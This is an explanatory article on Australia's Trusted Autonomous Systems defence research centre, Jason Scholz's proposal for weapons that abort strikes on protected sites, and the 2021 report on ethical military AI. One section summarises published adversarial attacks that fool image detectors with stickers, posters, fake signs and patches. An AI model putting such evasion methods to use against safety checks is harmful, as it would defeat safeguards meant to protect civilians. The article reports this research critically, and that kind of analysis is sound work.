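# The Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre: Jason Scholz and the ethics of military AI in Australia

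## How the centre was set up, funded and led

The Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre (TAS) is a not-for-profit company in Brisbane that the Australian government set up to develop robots and other autonomous systems for the Australian Defence Force (ADF). An autonomous system is a machine that carries out some tasks without a person directing each step, such as an underwater vehicle that hunts for mines. The government announced the centre in July 2017 and launched it in May 2018. By 2024 it had delivered 23 projects with arms manufacturers, small firms and universities. It also paid for work on the ethics and law of such machines. Jason Scholz, a defence scientist who was its chief executive in the early years, made his own case for weapons that can abort unlawful attacks, and co-wrote a 2021 report, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, with three others. The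 British research programme Trustworthy Autonomous Systems is separate.

### A research centre with one customer

Australia has funded Cooperative Research Centres since 1990. Each brings companies, universities and government laboratories together to work on a shared problem for a fixed number of years. By the time the military version appeared, the scheme had supported more than 215 centres and received over $4.2 billion (all sums are in Australian dollars).

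The military version changed who chose the research field. The Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), the Department of Defence's research arm, explained in *Defence Cooperative Research Centre Program* that Defence (the department and the ADF) would choose the field before a centre existed, and that everyone who joined would have to work towards goals Defence had published. The money came from the Next Generation Technologies Fund, a ten-year fund for military research that grew out of a 2016 policy statement on the defence industry.

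To set up a centre, the minister named a chair, set a funding ceiling and listed priorities. The chair recruited founding participants and wrote a plan, which the minister could accept or refuse. The participants then formed a company limited by guarantee, a legal form that Australian charities and clubs often use. Such a company has no shareholders, and its members promise only a fixed sum towards its debts if it fails. Finally, the company signed a grant agreement with the federal government.

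A board governed the company and approved its projects. Glen Schafer, who later became chief executive, described TAS to Defence Connect, a trade news outlet, as an "independent, above-the-line entity". Its independence was limited, because Defence evaluated the centre every year against the goals it had set, and DSTG was one of the four founding members.

The other three were BAE Systems Australia, the weapons firm DefendTex and RMIT University in Melbourne, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *First Defence Cooperative Research Centre Formed* (2017). The founding chair, Jim McDowell, was a former chief executive of BAE Systems and by then chancellor of the University of South Australia. According to an earlier edition of the Defence Science and Technology Group brochure, his job was to find the founding participants and develop the research programme. So a former head of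 BAE assembled a centre in which BAE was a founding member and led one of the first three projects. The scheme's requirement that industry lead more or less encouraged this kind of arrangement.

McDowell drew up the plan with a panel of experts that included Ian Chubb, a former Chief Scientist of Australia. Chubb later chaired an external review of the centre, though he was not a complete outsider because he had advised on the original plan. Scholz's 2021 slides, *Current Initiatives & Opportunities*, listed the review among the centre's achievements and called it "successful".

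The centre formally launched in Brisbane on 23 May 2018, at a large international robotics conference convened by the Chief Defence Scientist, Alex Zelinsky. In April 2019 the government appointed Michele Allan to succeed McDowell as chair. *New Chair of Defence CRC for Trusted Autonomous Systems* (Australian Department of Defence, 2019) gives her background as food and agribusiness. She was chancellor of Charles Sturt University and chair of Meat and Livestock Australia. The minister wanted her to turn the centre's research into equipment the ADF could use.

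### Where the money came from and where it went

Ministers described the federal contribution as $8 million a year, up to $50 million over seven years. *Grant Award View* (2020), the entry on the government's grants register, GrantConnect, lists $55 million including sales tax, for a term from 26 March 2018 to 30 June 2024. The figures are roughly consistent, since six and a quarter years at $8 million a year comes to $50 million, and the 10 per cent tax brings that to $55 million.

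Queensland, which had won a competition to host the headquarters, matched the $50 million, partly in kind. The ADF also funded work directly. In 2021 Scholz put total commitments at more than $250 million across 14 projects and two "common-good activities", his term for work on ethics, law and safety assurance intended to benefit civilian users too. He gave no breakdown, and such commitments can include staff time and equipment.

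By 2024 the centre had 23 projects and two common-good activities. Only six of the projects and one of the activities had received money from the Next Generation Technologies Fund. The other 17 projects must have been funded from other sources, which means the centre had grown well beyond its founding grant.

A project was supposed to start from something the ADF needed. The centre developed a proposal with its participants and a scientific and engineering advisory panel. The board then approved it and chose which organisations would take part, and those organisations signed a project agreement. In his slides, Scholz named the basis for selection as the Heilmeier Catechism, a list of questions from a former head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency: what are you trying to do, who cares, what will it cost, how will you know if it worked?

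A company then led the project, and academics and government scientists worked for it as subcontractors. Laird (2021), in *The Eco-System for Next Generation Autonomous Systems and Shaping a Way Ahead*, called this arrangement novel. It was meant to get inventions across the "valley of death", the gap between a working prototype and a product someone will buy, where much military research fails.

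The company generally owned the intellectual property, while Defence received a royalty-free licence to use it for research. Although Defence had helped pay for the work, it would normally have to buy the resulting technology to equip its forces.

The first three projects went to large foreign-owned contractors. BAE Systems led the land project, Thales the maritime project and Lockheed Martin the air project, with smaller Australian firms and universities working under them. Thales's work became "MCM in a Day", an attempt to use teams of robotic vessels to clear mines before an amphibious landing. BAE's became a system for running several uncrewed ground vehicles at once while they spot and evade threats.

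The small firm Consunet followed this route roughly as intended. In December 2017 it appeared far down the list of participants in Lockheed Martin's project. It later led its own project, on software that allocates radio spectrum when the airwaves are crowded or an enemy is jamming them. By 2024 Lockheed Martin was praising Consunet's contribution to Air 6500-1, a major ADF programme for managing air battles. That account comes from a promotional article in Defence Connect, and the praise comes from a business partner. Other projects got less far, and one line of work on high-altitude airships ended with an initial test flight. Athena AI, a targeting aid that found military buyers, also came out of the centre.

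### Scholz, Schafer and the company today

Scholz came to the centre from government defence science. Few sources cover that earlier career. The *RMIT University* page on LittleSis, a public database of institutional ties, links him to Defence Science and Technology, and his own slides cite work on command and control with Dale Lambert going back to 1999. He also edited the book *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* with Hussein Abbass and Darryn Reid.

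Scholz's later work returned to the idea that a commander should tell machines what to achieve, the machines should report what they can do, and the two sides should agree on something like a contract. The machines could then subcontract to other machines. Scholz worked on the 2018 exercise Autonomous Warrior, in which a single operator at a workstation controlled 13 semi-autonomous vehicles in the air, on land, on the water and under it. He described it as the Royal Australian Navy's biggest trial of autonomous systems to that date. As chief executive, he pressed for forces that combined the "complex, large and few", such as crewed ships and aircraft, with the "smart, small and many", cheap machines that a commander could accept losing.

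He also held a tenured post as Innovation Professor at RMIT, and in 2021 he won the McNeil Prize, which goes to someone from Australian industry for an outstanding contribution to the navy's capabilities. He had previously worked in government science, so his career, like the centre, spanned government, industry and universities.

Scholz was still chief executive on 27 May 2021, when Laird interviewed him, and Schafer had the job by 2024. No public explanation for the change or clear record of Scholz's later work has been found.

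Schafer's remarks in 2024 read in places like a farewell. He described the centre's public toolkits as part of its "legacy" and hoped that TAS could "continue to play a role". The federal grant ran out that June, but the company did not close. The Queensland Government's directory entry, *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited (TAS)*, records that the company changed its name from Defence CRC TAS Limited, which dropped the reference to the research-centre scheme. Defence IQ's conference page, *Glen Schafer*, listed him as chief executive for panels on Tuesday 11 and Wednesday 12 November, dates that fit the 2025 calendar.

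The company used to choose and fund other organisations' inventions, but it now seems to be selling one, or at least to be advertising one. AIDN's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited*, an undated listing in an industry directory, advertises technology that lets one person command many robots to military and civilian buyers. The listing puts the company's work of bringing firms and academics together for Defence under "history". The product looks much like the "common control" project in Scholz's 2021 slides.

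### The law that the machines have to satisfy

Any weapon developed through these projects would have to comply with international humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in armed conflict. Its central duty, distinction, requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to aim only at fighters and military objects. The law also protects medical staff, hospitals, and soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Even against a lawful target, an attack is illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and commanders must take feasible precautions to minimise that harm.

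These rules apply at the moment of attack, but Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds Australia, applies years earlier. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this an Article 36 review. Each state conducts its own, and the treaty doesn't set a procedure, provide for an outside inspector or require the state to publish the result.

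A legal reviewer can assess a new artillery shell by having it fired and measuring the fragments. With an autonomous system, she also has to judge how it will behave in places where it hasn't been tested, and whether her assessment will still hold after the next software update. Scholz told Laird that small, cheap machines would not need thirty years of engineering documentation, and that "to add a new capability you just download it as software". He saw these as advantages for procurement, but a new capability may need a new legal review, and reviewers rely on documentation.

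Scholz listed Article 36 reviews among the centre's legal work, together with liability, export controls, the legal status of uncrewed aircraft and vessels, and the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. A Trusted Autonomous Systems fact sheet lists International Weapons Review, a Queensland business, among the participants.

### The Queensland and UNSW programme

The centre went to two universities for sustained research on law and ethics. In March 2019 the University of Queensland's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019) announced a five-year, $9 million study with UNSW Canberra, the University of New South Wales campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The university called it the biggest investment anywhere in understanding the social dimension of military robotics, but gave no comparison. Rain Liivoja of the Queensland law school led the work with Jai Galliott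 of UNSW. The University of Queensland's *Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems* gives its dates as January 2019 to June 2024, the month the federal grant also ended.

Liivoja said the researchers would clarify the legal and ethical limits on autonomous systems and look for ways autonomy could improve compliance with the law and with social values. He suggested that such systems might be more reliable than human decision-makers in some high-risk situations and so save lives. Galliott was interested in the people who would use the machines. He said trusted cooperation between people and machines was almost impossible without first understanding the users' ethical and legal values.

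Some of Galliott's publications from these years follow that line. He and Austin Wyatt wrote two articles, in 2020 and 2021, on how future Australian officers see the risks and benefits of autonomous weapons and how much weight they give to particular design factors. He was also one of Scholz's three co-authors on "Ethical Weapons", a 2020 book chapter that argued for putting AI into weapons.

The centre's own ethics staff, including Kate Devitt, had a more practical job than the university programme, which dealt with scholarly questions. They had to help companies with projects under way work out what to do. Devitt was the first-named author of the 2021 report, which set out a procedure for people who build and buy military AI. The centre also ran an Ethics Uplift Program, which was meant to build lasting ethical expertise in Australian industry and universities and to teach developers how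 to make ethical and legal autonomous systems.

### Can a weapons developer pay for its own ethics?

All of this research drew on money from a body whose purpose, according to Scholz's slides, was to advance technology for "asymmetric advantage so the ADF can fight and win". *The circulation of power and ethics in AI, robotics, and autonomy research in Australia*, an essay published by Circus Bazaar, draws on critics of the technology industry to examine the worry that such funding could influence research. Thao Phan and colleagues had argued that large technology companies treat ethics as something to procure. Meredith Whittaker had argued that industry money determines which questions seem worth asking, even when no individual researcher is compromised.

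The essayist applies both points to Defence, arguing that ethics and trust become problems to solve there on the way to military advantage. On this account, soldiers must trust a machine before they will use it, and the public must trust Defence before it will tolerate the machine. The essayist had researched trust under a Defence contract and remembers someone in a meeting asking whether trust could itself be used as a weapon.

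The objection is that a funder's purpose influences what research it selects, and this is a real problem even if nobody took a bribe. A funder that exists to develop autonomous systems will pay for research on how to build them ethically, but it has little reason to pay for research on whether the country should do without some of them. The aims that Liivoja and Galliott announced in 2019 fit this description.

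UNSW's capabilities page for its team in this field lists the team's competitive advantages, which include experience in "positively managing the media's coverage of trusted technologies" and expertise in influencing regulation, including at the United Nations. It names the Australian and American defence departments and the centre as partners. A group that advertises itself this way would find it hard to tell the public that one of those technologies was a mistake. Galliott's chapter with Scholz raises a similar difficulty, because Scholz ran the body that was funding Galliott's programme. That does not show that the money influenced the argument, and Galliott may well have believed it anyway.

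Defenders of the arrangement can reply that only researchers embedded in a project can change its design. An outside critic sees the weapon after engineers have made the main design choices, and may never see the classified parts. UNSW comes close to making this argument when it offers "value-sensitive design", a method that builds human values into a product's requirements from the start, and notes that many of its people hold security clearances.

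This reply has considerable merit, because a journal article does not by itself change what an operator sees on a targeting screen. But it does not answer the point about selection, since a researcher hired to improve a system is badly placed to conclude that nobody should build it. It also leaves open whose values go into the system. UNSW refers to "specific organisational values", which in a military project presumably means the client's. The claim that embedded researchers change designs can be tested against cases, such as whether engineers removed a feature or the board rejected a project because an ethicist objected.

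## Scholz's argument for weapons that abort unlawful attacks

In November 2017 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots sent Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull a letter on behalf of Australia's AI researchers. The researchers asked him to oppose "weaponizing AI" and warned that machines would otherwise determine who lives and who dies. Scholz was then the centre's chief scientist. Galliott and Scholz (2018) replied in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* that a ban on AI in weapons would rule out a way of saving lives.

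They started from the harm that ordinary weapons already do, such as when a guided bomb hits a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it, or a missile strikes a Red Cross building. They asked why a weapon with an advanced seeker, the sensor that steers it to its target, could not recognise a red cross and abort the strike.

Scholz's later work offers some evidence for this premise. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cited an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, which attributed the vast majority to human error. Attackers missed signs that civilians were present, or mistook civilians for fighters. In 2015 American forces struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan that had reported its position and displayed a red crescent. The Saudi-led coalition made similar mistakes in Yemen.

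### How the brake would work

Galliott and Scholz called their proposal "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI. People choose the target in the usual way and send the target data to the weapon. As the weapon approaches, its sensor searches the area it is about to hit for a protected symbol, a protected site, a sign of surrender or someone too badly hurt to fight. If it detects one that the planners did not expect, a hard-coded rule overrides the order and the weapon carries out a failsafe action. The system logs the event for later review. It cannot pick another target or start an attack.

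The proposal does not specify the failsafe action. A drone could fly home, but a missile already in flight has to come down somewhere, and someone would have to choose that place in advance.

The easiest check uses a stored list of the coordinates of hospitals, schools and religious sites, and needs no image recognition. Such a list might have been enough in Afghanistan and Yemen, where the hospitals were already on no-strike lists and many of the attackers were working at short notice. Symbols are harder to check because a coloured cross may not show up on the infrared sensors that many militaries use, and dust or darkness can hide it from an ordinary camera.

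By 2021 developers had run some early trials. Devitt and colleagues showed Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, picking out red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. Two companies, Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies, tested surrender detection in a project for the centre. Their system labelled a person with a white flag, another with hands behind the head, and a pair with raised hands standing apart from a rifle. The published results are example images without error rates, so they don't show how often the system missed someone.

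The word "unexpected" greatly limits the proposal. MinAI corrects mistakes, so it does not spare a protected site that the planners knew about and approved as a target. Galliott and Scholz included this exemption because an enemy may paint a red cross on an ammunition store, and planners who have found out need a weapon that will attack despite the cross. But a commander who knows that a building is a working hospital, and wants it destroyed anyway, could use the same exemption. Devitt and colleagues cite evidence that Russia and Syria attacked medical facilities on purpose. MinAI would not have stopped those attacks, because the people who ordered them could have listed the hospital as expected.

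### Why MinAI is a duty and MaxAI is optional

"Maximally-just" AI, or MaxAI, is at the other end of the scale and would reason about everything that law and ethics permit, forbid or require. The most advanced attempt that Galliott and Scholz knew of was the "ethical governor", a prototype by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. One program in the robot proposes an attack, and the governor tests the proposal against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, using formal logic about duties and prohibitions. The governor therefore has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, whereas MinAI only has to recognise protected symbols, protected places or signs of surrender.

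MaxAI could carry out an attack that morality requires but that the engineers never foresaw, which MinAI cannot do. Galliott and Scholz accept that this is a benefit, but they call MaxAI supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. A machine that balances competing interests can get the balance wrong and kill someone as a result, and its decisions are further removed from any human's.

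They also objected on practical grounds that neural networks could not explain their reasoning, that operators who relied on them might lose their own moral judgement, and that a cheap disposable weapon might not carry a powerful enough computer. MinAI, they argued, could use existing technology, and the normal targeting process would control its risks.

Some of these practical objections are now dated because they relied partly on chatbot failures such as Microsoft's Tay and on doubts about how soon general AI would arrive. The moral argument is still more convincing, because a system that can only cancel attacks won't directly kill anyone the original order would have spared, leaving aside where an aborted missile lands.

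But cancelling an attack can also get people killed, for instance when the target was firing on friendly troops. Militaries have a duty to fit MinAI only if the lives it saves outweigh those deaths, and that depends on error rates that Galliott and Scholz did not have. They seem to waver on whether the duty exists. Their title refers to a "moral imperative", but in the body of the paper they reach the weaker conclusion that "we are ethically justified" in developing MinAI.

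### Fake crosses and altered signs

An enemy who knows that a missile will abort when it detects a red cross has an incentive to paint one on military targets. Galliott and Scholz call this perfidy, an illegal abuse of an opponent's respect for the law. They reply that planners could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, that surveillance would tend to spot such a distinctive symbol, and that the weapon would ignore symbols it had been programmed to expect.

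Devitt and colleagues later added that the detector should look at the whole object, so that a red cross on the outline of a tank would register as a conflict. They also suggested checking other sources, such as official beacons on aid vehicles and satellite images of nearby forces. These measures are sensible, but they complicate the safeguard, because a weapon that must decide whether the cross or the tank is better evidence is doing some of the reasoning that made MaxAI risky.

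A cleverer enemy could alter an object so that a machine would misidentify it but a person would not. In one experiment, Kevin Eykholt's team put stickers on stop signs, and a neural network classified every one as a 45-mph speed sign. A weapon might similarly miss a real red cross, or detect one where people see none.

Galliott and Scholz took their answer from *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu et al., 2017). A classifier receives a picture of one object and names it, whereas a detector must first find the object in a larger scene. Eykholt's team had cropped the images to the sign before giving them to the classifier. Lu's team tested two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and the altered signs fooled neither.

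This answer was out of date before Galliott and Scholz published it. In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry themselves showed in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that they could fool both detectors. The changes had to be large and visible. When the team stuck three printed patterns onto a real stop sign, two of the three worked only occasionally.

By July 2018, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues had adapted their own method to object detectors (*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, 2018). Outdoors, a printed poster over the sign fooled YOLO in 72.5% of video frames, and stickers fooled it in 63.5%. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN, the detector used in the later Red Cross demonstration, in 40.2% of frames.

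*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that it is easier to put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down than to design a special pattern to fool a detector, and that detectors miss some untouched signs anyway. For MinAI, smoke or a torn flag may matter more than any sophisticated attack.

Newer tests on cars suggest that a weapons designer should worry more about fake signs than hidden ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, method and car, 28 had no effect and the other two worked every time. One likely reason for the failures is that the cars remember a sign once they have detected it, so a fake sign has to fool them only once, but a real one has to stay hidden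 the whole time.

Ma, Wang and colleagues tested fakes of this kind in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025). The fakes look like logos or graffiti to people, but cars recognise them as traffic signs. The fakes succeeded in 83.3% of physical tests overall, and in 97% of tests on the systems of two leading car brands.

MinAI would have the same asymmetry if a single sighting of a red cross were enough to abort a strike. Hiding a hospital from it would be hard, but disguising a missile launcher would be easier, perhaps with a pattern that no human analyst would recognise as a cross. That possibility weakens the reply that surveillance would spot fake symbols. The percentages don't apply to MinAI, because a military seeker may use radar or infrared as well as a camera.

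Detectors remain vulnerable in 2026. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes patches that strongly suppress detection by Faster R-CNN and a later version of YOLO, and substantially suppress it in a newer type of detector. In a small pilot, printed patches also caused repeated errors. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that defences are still weak against unfamiliar kinds of patch. Galliott and Scholz wanted MinAI's code and data to be public so that researchers could keep testing and hardening it. That would help, but it would also give attackers a copy to practise on.

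### What happens if commanders rely on it

Devitt and colleagues set out the possible errors in a table of eight cases, which vary by whether an object is protected, whether the operator believes it is and whether the machine identifies it as protected. The machine changes the outcome in only two cases, when the operator is ready to attack an object that the machine identifies as protected. If the machine is right, it prevents an unlawful strike, and if it is wrong, it stops a lawful one. Devitt and colleagues describe the system as a safety net that doesn't detract from anything a human would do.

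This assumes that people are as careful when they have the detector as they were without it. An invented example shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose that a military plans 1,000 strikes, 5 of which would hit protected sites by mistake. The detector catches 80% of those 5 and wrongly aborts 2% of the other 995.

| Invented example: 1,000 planned strikes | No detector | Detector, same care | Detector, less care |
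|---|---|---|---|
| Planned strikes on protected sites | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Unlawful strikes stopped | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Unlawful strikes carried out | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Lawful strikes wrongly aborted | 0 | about 20 | about 20 |

If planners check targets as carefully as before, the detector prevents four unlawful strikes but also stops about 20 lawful ones. Five out of six aborts are false alarms, so commanders might well want to be able to switch it off. In the last column, planners check targets less carefully because they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes, and wrongly chosen targets rise from 5 to 25. Five unlawful strikes then get through, as many as with no detector, and the military still loses the lawful strikes. A better detector could offset more carelessness. If it caught 95% of unlawful strikes, wrongly chosen targets would have to rise twentyfold, to 100, before the benefit disappeared.

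The example also treats 80% as a fixed property of the detector. Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that reliability depends on where people use a weapon and how well they understand it. Anti-radiation missiles, for example, home in on the strongest radio source and generally can't tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. They behave predictably but are dangerous where both are present. Similarly, a catch rate measured on a test range on a clear day would be a poor guide to the rate in a dusty city at night.

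It is unknown how far MinAI would change planners' behaviour, but work on related systems gives grounds for concern. Johnson, in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, warns that decision aids can weaken human moral agency through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, examined military AI in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. They concluded that formal human oversight exists, but that automation bias, incentives and the opacity of the systems undermine it. Many such systems advise people, whereas MinAI does nothing visible until it aborts a strike, so its effect on planners could be weaker or different.

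In 2018 Galliott and Scholz warned that operators might lose their moral skills by relying on complex AI, but they did not apply the warning to MinAI. Galliott and Scholz's *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (2020) does address complacency. One of its 14 guidelines calls for awareness and recording of "responsibility transfers". Records alone won't make planners more careful, but they could help if commanders treated each justified abort as a near miss and investigated how the target had got through planning.

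### Does MinAI answer the case for a ban?

Galliott and Scholz read the 2017 letter as a call to ban all AI in weapons, and its demand for a stand against "weaponizing AI" supports that reading. But the letter warned of a narrower danger, that machines would decide who dies. With MinAI, people still choose the target, and the machine can only call off the attack. A country could therefore ban weapons that choose their own human targets and require MinAI in the rest. So the argument works against a ban on all AI in weapons, but not against a ban on autonomous ones.

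Supporters of a ban may still worry about the political effect of Scholz's argument. Many of them object that autonomous weapons can't distinguish civilians from fighters. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, point out that this objection makes the weapons acceptable once people believe they can. A weapon that recognises hospitals and surrendering soldiers would seem to meet it. Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first instead, because an objection based on dignity can hold even if the weapon never mistakes its target.

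Gillen (2024), in *AI for the Armed Forces Does not Need a Special Morality!*, similarly holds that people may not hand over life-and-death decisions to AI, and that autonomous weapons may directly target only enemy weapons. MinAI would not enforce that limit on targets, because it does not protect an enemy soldier who is neither wounded nor surrendering.

Dignity is also a contested basis for a ban. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* notes that dignity is hard to define, and that supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on which feature of autonomous weapons always violates it. These are problems for the ban's supporters, but a more accurate detector would not affect them.

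### Scholz's plans for a more autonomous force

Scholz's public remarks go well beyond MinAI. Laird reports that at a Williams Foundation seminar in April 2021, Scholz called for leaders with "an appetite for risk" in pursuing disruptive change. One fairly benign example he gave was high-altitude balloons, which could carry sensors and radios at 50,000 to 70,000 feet, cost a few thousand dollars each and fly perhaps six times. Commanders could send them to places where they would not risk anything more valuable.

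His idea that commanders should set goals and let machines subcontract the work is harder to fit with MinAI. The 2018 proposal assumes that a person has chosen the target and that the weapon checks for that person's mistakes. If the commander sets only a goal, a machine may end up choosing the target, and MinAI would then be one machine checking another. Laird does not report who Scholz thought should choose targets in such a force.

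In their later paper, Devitt and colleagues accept that autonomous systems are coming to war and insist that moral responsibility stays with humans. They propose a shared communications network through which hospitals, aid convoys and surrendering soldiers could identify themselves to all sides. The messages would go onto a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. A soldier could signal surrender by sending a text message or switching on a beacon, so a weapon would not have to depend on its own camera to recognise it.

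The network was still a concept, although developers had tested the messaging protocol behind it. It would need working communications in a war zone and armies willing to let their soldiers carry the beacons. An army that does not want its soldiers to surrender has a reason to refuse. In 2020, Galliott and Scholz listed the denial of surrender technology among the potential consequences of MinAI.

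## The 2021 report "A Method for Ethical AI in Defence"

In 2018 Plan Jericho, an innovation team in the Royal Australian Air Force, began planning a workshop on the ethics of military AI. DSTG and the centre joined as organisers early in 2019. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) reports the workshop's results and proposes a procedure for people who build or buy military AI. Its copyright line gives 2020, but Defence released the report on 16 February 2021.

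The four authors came from the three organising bodies. Kate Devitt worked for both DSTG and the centre, Michael Gan was a wing commander in Plan Jericho, Scholz ran the centre, and Robert Bolia was a research leader at DSTG. They state on the cover, and again inside, that the report "does not represent an official position of Defence". In its announcement, the Australian Department of Defence (2021) likewise described the contents as suggestions and a starting point.

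### The workshop in Canberra

The workshop ran from 30 July to 1 August 2019 and drew 104 people from 45 organisations. The attendees included military officers, AI developers, philosophers, lawyers, journalists and staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross, as well as people from BAE Systems, Thales and DefendTex. Scholz, Galliott and Liivoja were among the speakers. The list of organisations includes no group that campaigns against autonomous weapons.

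The defence analyst Marcus Hellyer, who attended the event, wrote in Open Forum's *An ethical role for AI in defence* that its overall tenor was that the ethical issues were "significant but manageable". This did not surprise him, given who had sponsored it.

The organisers gave participants no definition of AI. They seated them at eight tables, each for a different kind of military use, such as attacking targets, supplying troops or managing personnel. The organisers acknowledged "significant evidence" that AI would affect command more than any other function, but left it out because it overlaps with everything else and might confuse the civilians.

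### How BetterBeliefs sorted the ideas

Participants recorded their ideas on BetterBeliefs, an online platform a little like Reddit. A user posts a hypothesis, a simple claim that a reasonable person could accept or reject. The organisers' example was that dogs should be the only companion animals in the cabin on domestic flights. Other users vote for or against the hypothesis, attach links to evidence on either side and rate the evidence with stars. The organisers gave a prize to the person who contributed and rated evidence best.

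Of the 104 attendees, 56 used the platform. They posted 84 hypotheses and 227 items of evidence, rated the evidence 637 times and cast 964 votes. That is an average of 2.7 items of evidence and 11.5 votes for each hypothesis.

The platform turns this activity into two scores. The degree of belief runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the votes. Devitt, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian social platform for inclusive and evidence-based decision making*, explain that it comes from a standard statistical model for yes-or-no data, but they have not published the details. A textbook version of that model reproduces all nine sample scores in their paper, once rounded:

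degree of belief = (votes for + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2)

The added numbers prevent a few early votes from producing certainty. A single vote in favour gives 0.67, not 1. The second score, the weight of evidence, has no upper limit. It rises with the number and quality of supporting items, and refuting items lower it towards zero.

A hypothesis could become a basis for the report's topics only if it had a weight of evidence above 7, a degree of belief above 0.8, more than 2 items of evidence and more than 11 contributors. The example hypotheses below and their weights are invented, but their belief scores follow the formula above.

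| Invented hypothesis | Votes for / against | Degree of belief | Items of evidence | Weight of evidence | Contributors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders should study an AI system before they use it | 14 / 1 | 0.88 | 4 | 9 | 16 | Passes |
| AI should never write soldiers' performance reviews | 13 / 0 | 0.93 | 1 | 3 | 14 | Fails on evidence |
| No weapon should attack a person without a human's approval | 12 / 8 | 0.59 | 10 | 1 | 22 | Fails on belief and weight |

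The last hypothesis attracted the most people and the most evidence, and it fails because they disagreed. A hypothesis can also fail with fewer than eight opponents. If twelve people vote, two votes against bring the score down to 0.79. The thresholds therefore select for what a group of people with an interest in military AI can agree on, which is useful for a procurement guide. But someone who reads only the topics will not learn which questions divided the group.

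Devitt and colleagues write in the platform paper that "the controversy itself is evidence for decision-makers". The 2021 report nevertheless leaves out the contested hypotheses and recommends them for further study. It does the same with hypotheses that had plenty of belief but little evidence, or the reverse.

The evidence threshold may also be easier to meet than it looks. In the platform paper's 2018 health care sample, one hypothesis reached a weight of 7.5 with only two ratings. The decision-maker can move the thresholds with sliders, and Devitt and colleagues do not explain why they chose 7 and 0.8.

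### Five facets and twenty topics

The organisers grouped the surviving hypotheses into 20 topics under five headings, which they called facets. In addition to using the votes, they consulted people in Defence and compared their results with existing ethics frameworks, so it is hard to trace a topic back to a particular hypothesis.

| Facet | Question it asks, in brief | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for what the AI does? | Command; education |
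| Governance | How do people keep control of it? | Confidence; transparency; human factors; scope; resilience; effectiveness; integration |
| Trust | What would justify trusting it? | Safety; test and evaluation; supply chain; sovereign capability (not depending on foreign suppliers); misuse and risks; data subjects (people whose data the AI uses); authority pathway (AI that helps people make ethical decisions about attacks) |
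| Law | How can its use stay within the law? | De-escalation; protected symbols and surrender |
| Traceability | What record is there of its actions? | Accountability; explainability |

The attendees had found that existing lists of AI principles varied in kind and justification and could contradict one another. They also thought principles would be ineffective without a method and some form of governance. Devitt and colleagues therefore wrote each facet as a question for developers to consider. The law facet was the most distinctive, and they found no equivalent to it in the five civilian and military frameworks and reviews they used for comparison.

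Military commanders answer for what their forces do, a principle called command responsibility. Devitt and colleagues see two difficulties when those forces use AI. A commander has to understand how a system will behave and what its use could lead to, and it may be hard to identify any one person who made a given decision. The candidates include the programmer, the official who bought the system, the officer who deployed it and the operator who relied on it.

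Some participants suggested spreading responsibility across everyone whose actions contributed to the decision. This would protect an operator from becoming what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the person who absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. But if forty people share responsibility, each may feel little of it. The report leaves this problem to future research, though it recommends early education in AI for military personnel. Such education would do more to protect operators from unfair blame than to stop responsibility from being diluted.

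**Confidence reporting.** An officer who receives advice from a machine would like to know how sure the machine is. Many image classifiers already give a percentage, but it can mislead. Suppose a network has learned only two categories, truck and tank, and someone shows it an ambulance. It produces a raw score for each category, say 5 for truck and 1.5 for tank. A function called softmax then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

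e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + e¹·⁵) ≈ 97% truck

The 97% means only that the object looks much more like a truck than a tank. It leaves out the possibility that the object is neither. Devitt and colleagues therefore want a system to report both how likely its answer is and whether its training covered this sort of object. They admit that nobody has worked out how to convey several kinds of uncertainty without overloading the user. They also ask, without answering, what a commander is supposed to do with a figure of 65%.

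In the report's model, trust consists of competence (skills, reliability and experience) and integrity (motives, honesty and character). People can have one kind of trust without the other. For example, many drivers rely on Google Maps for directions but do not trust Google with their data.

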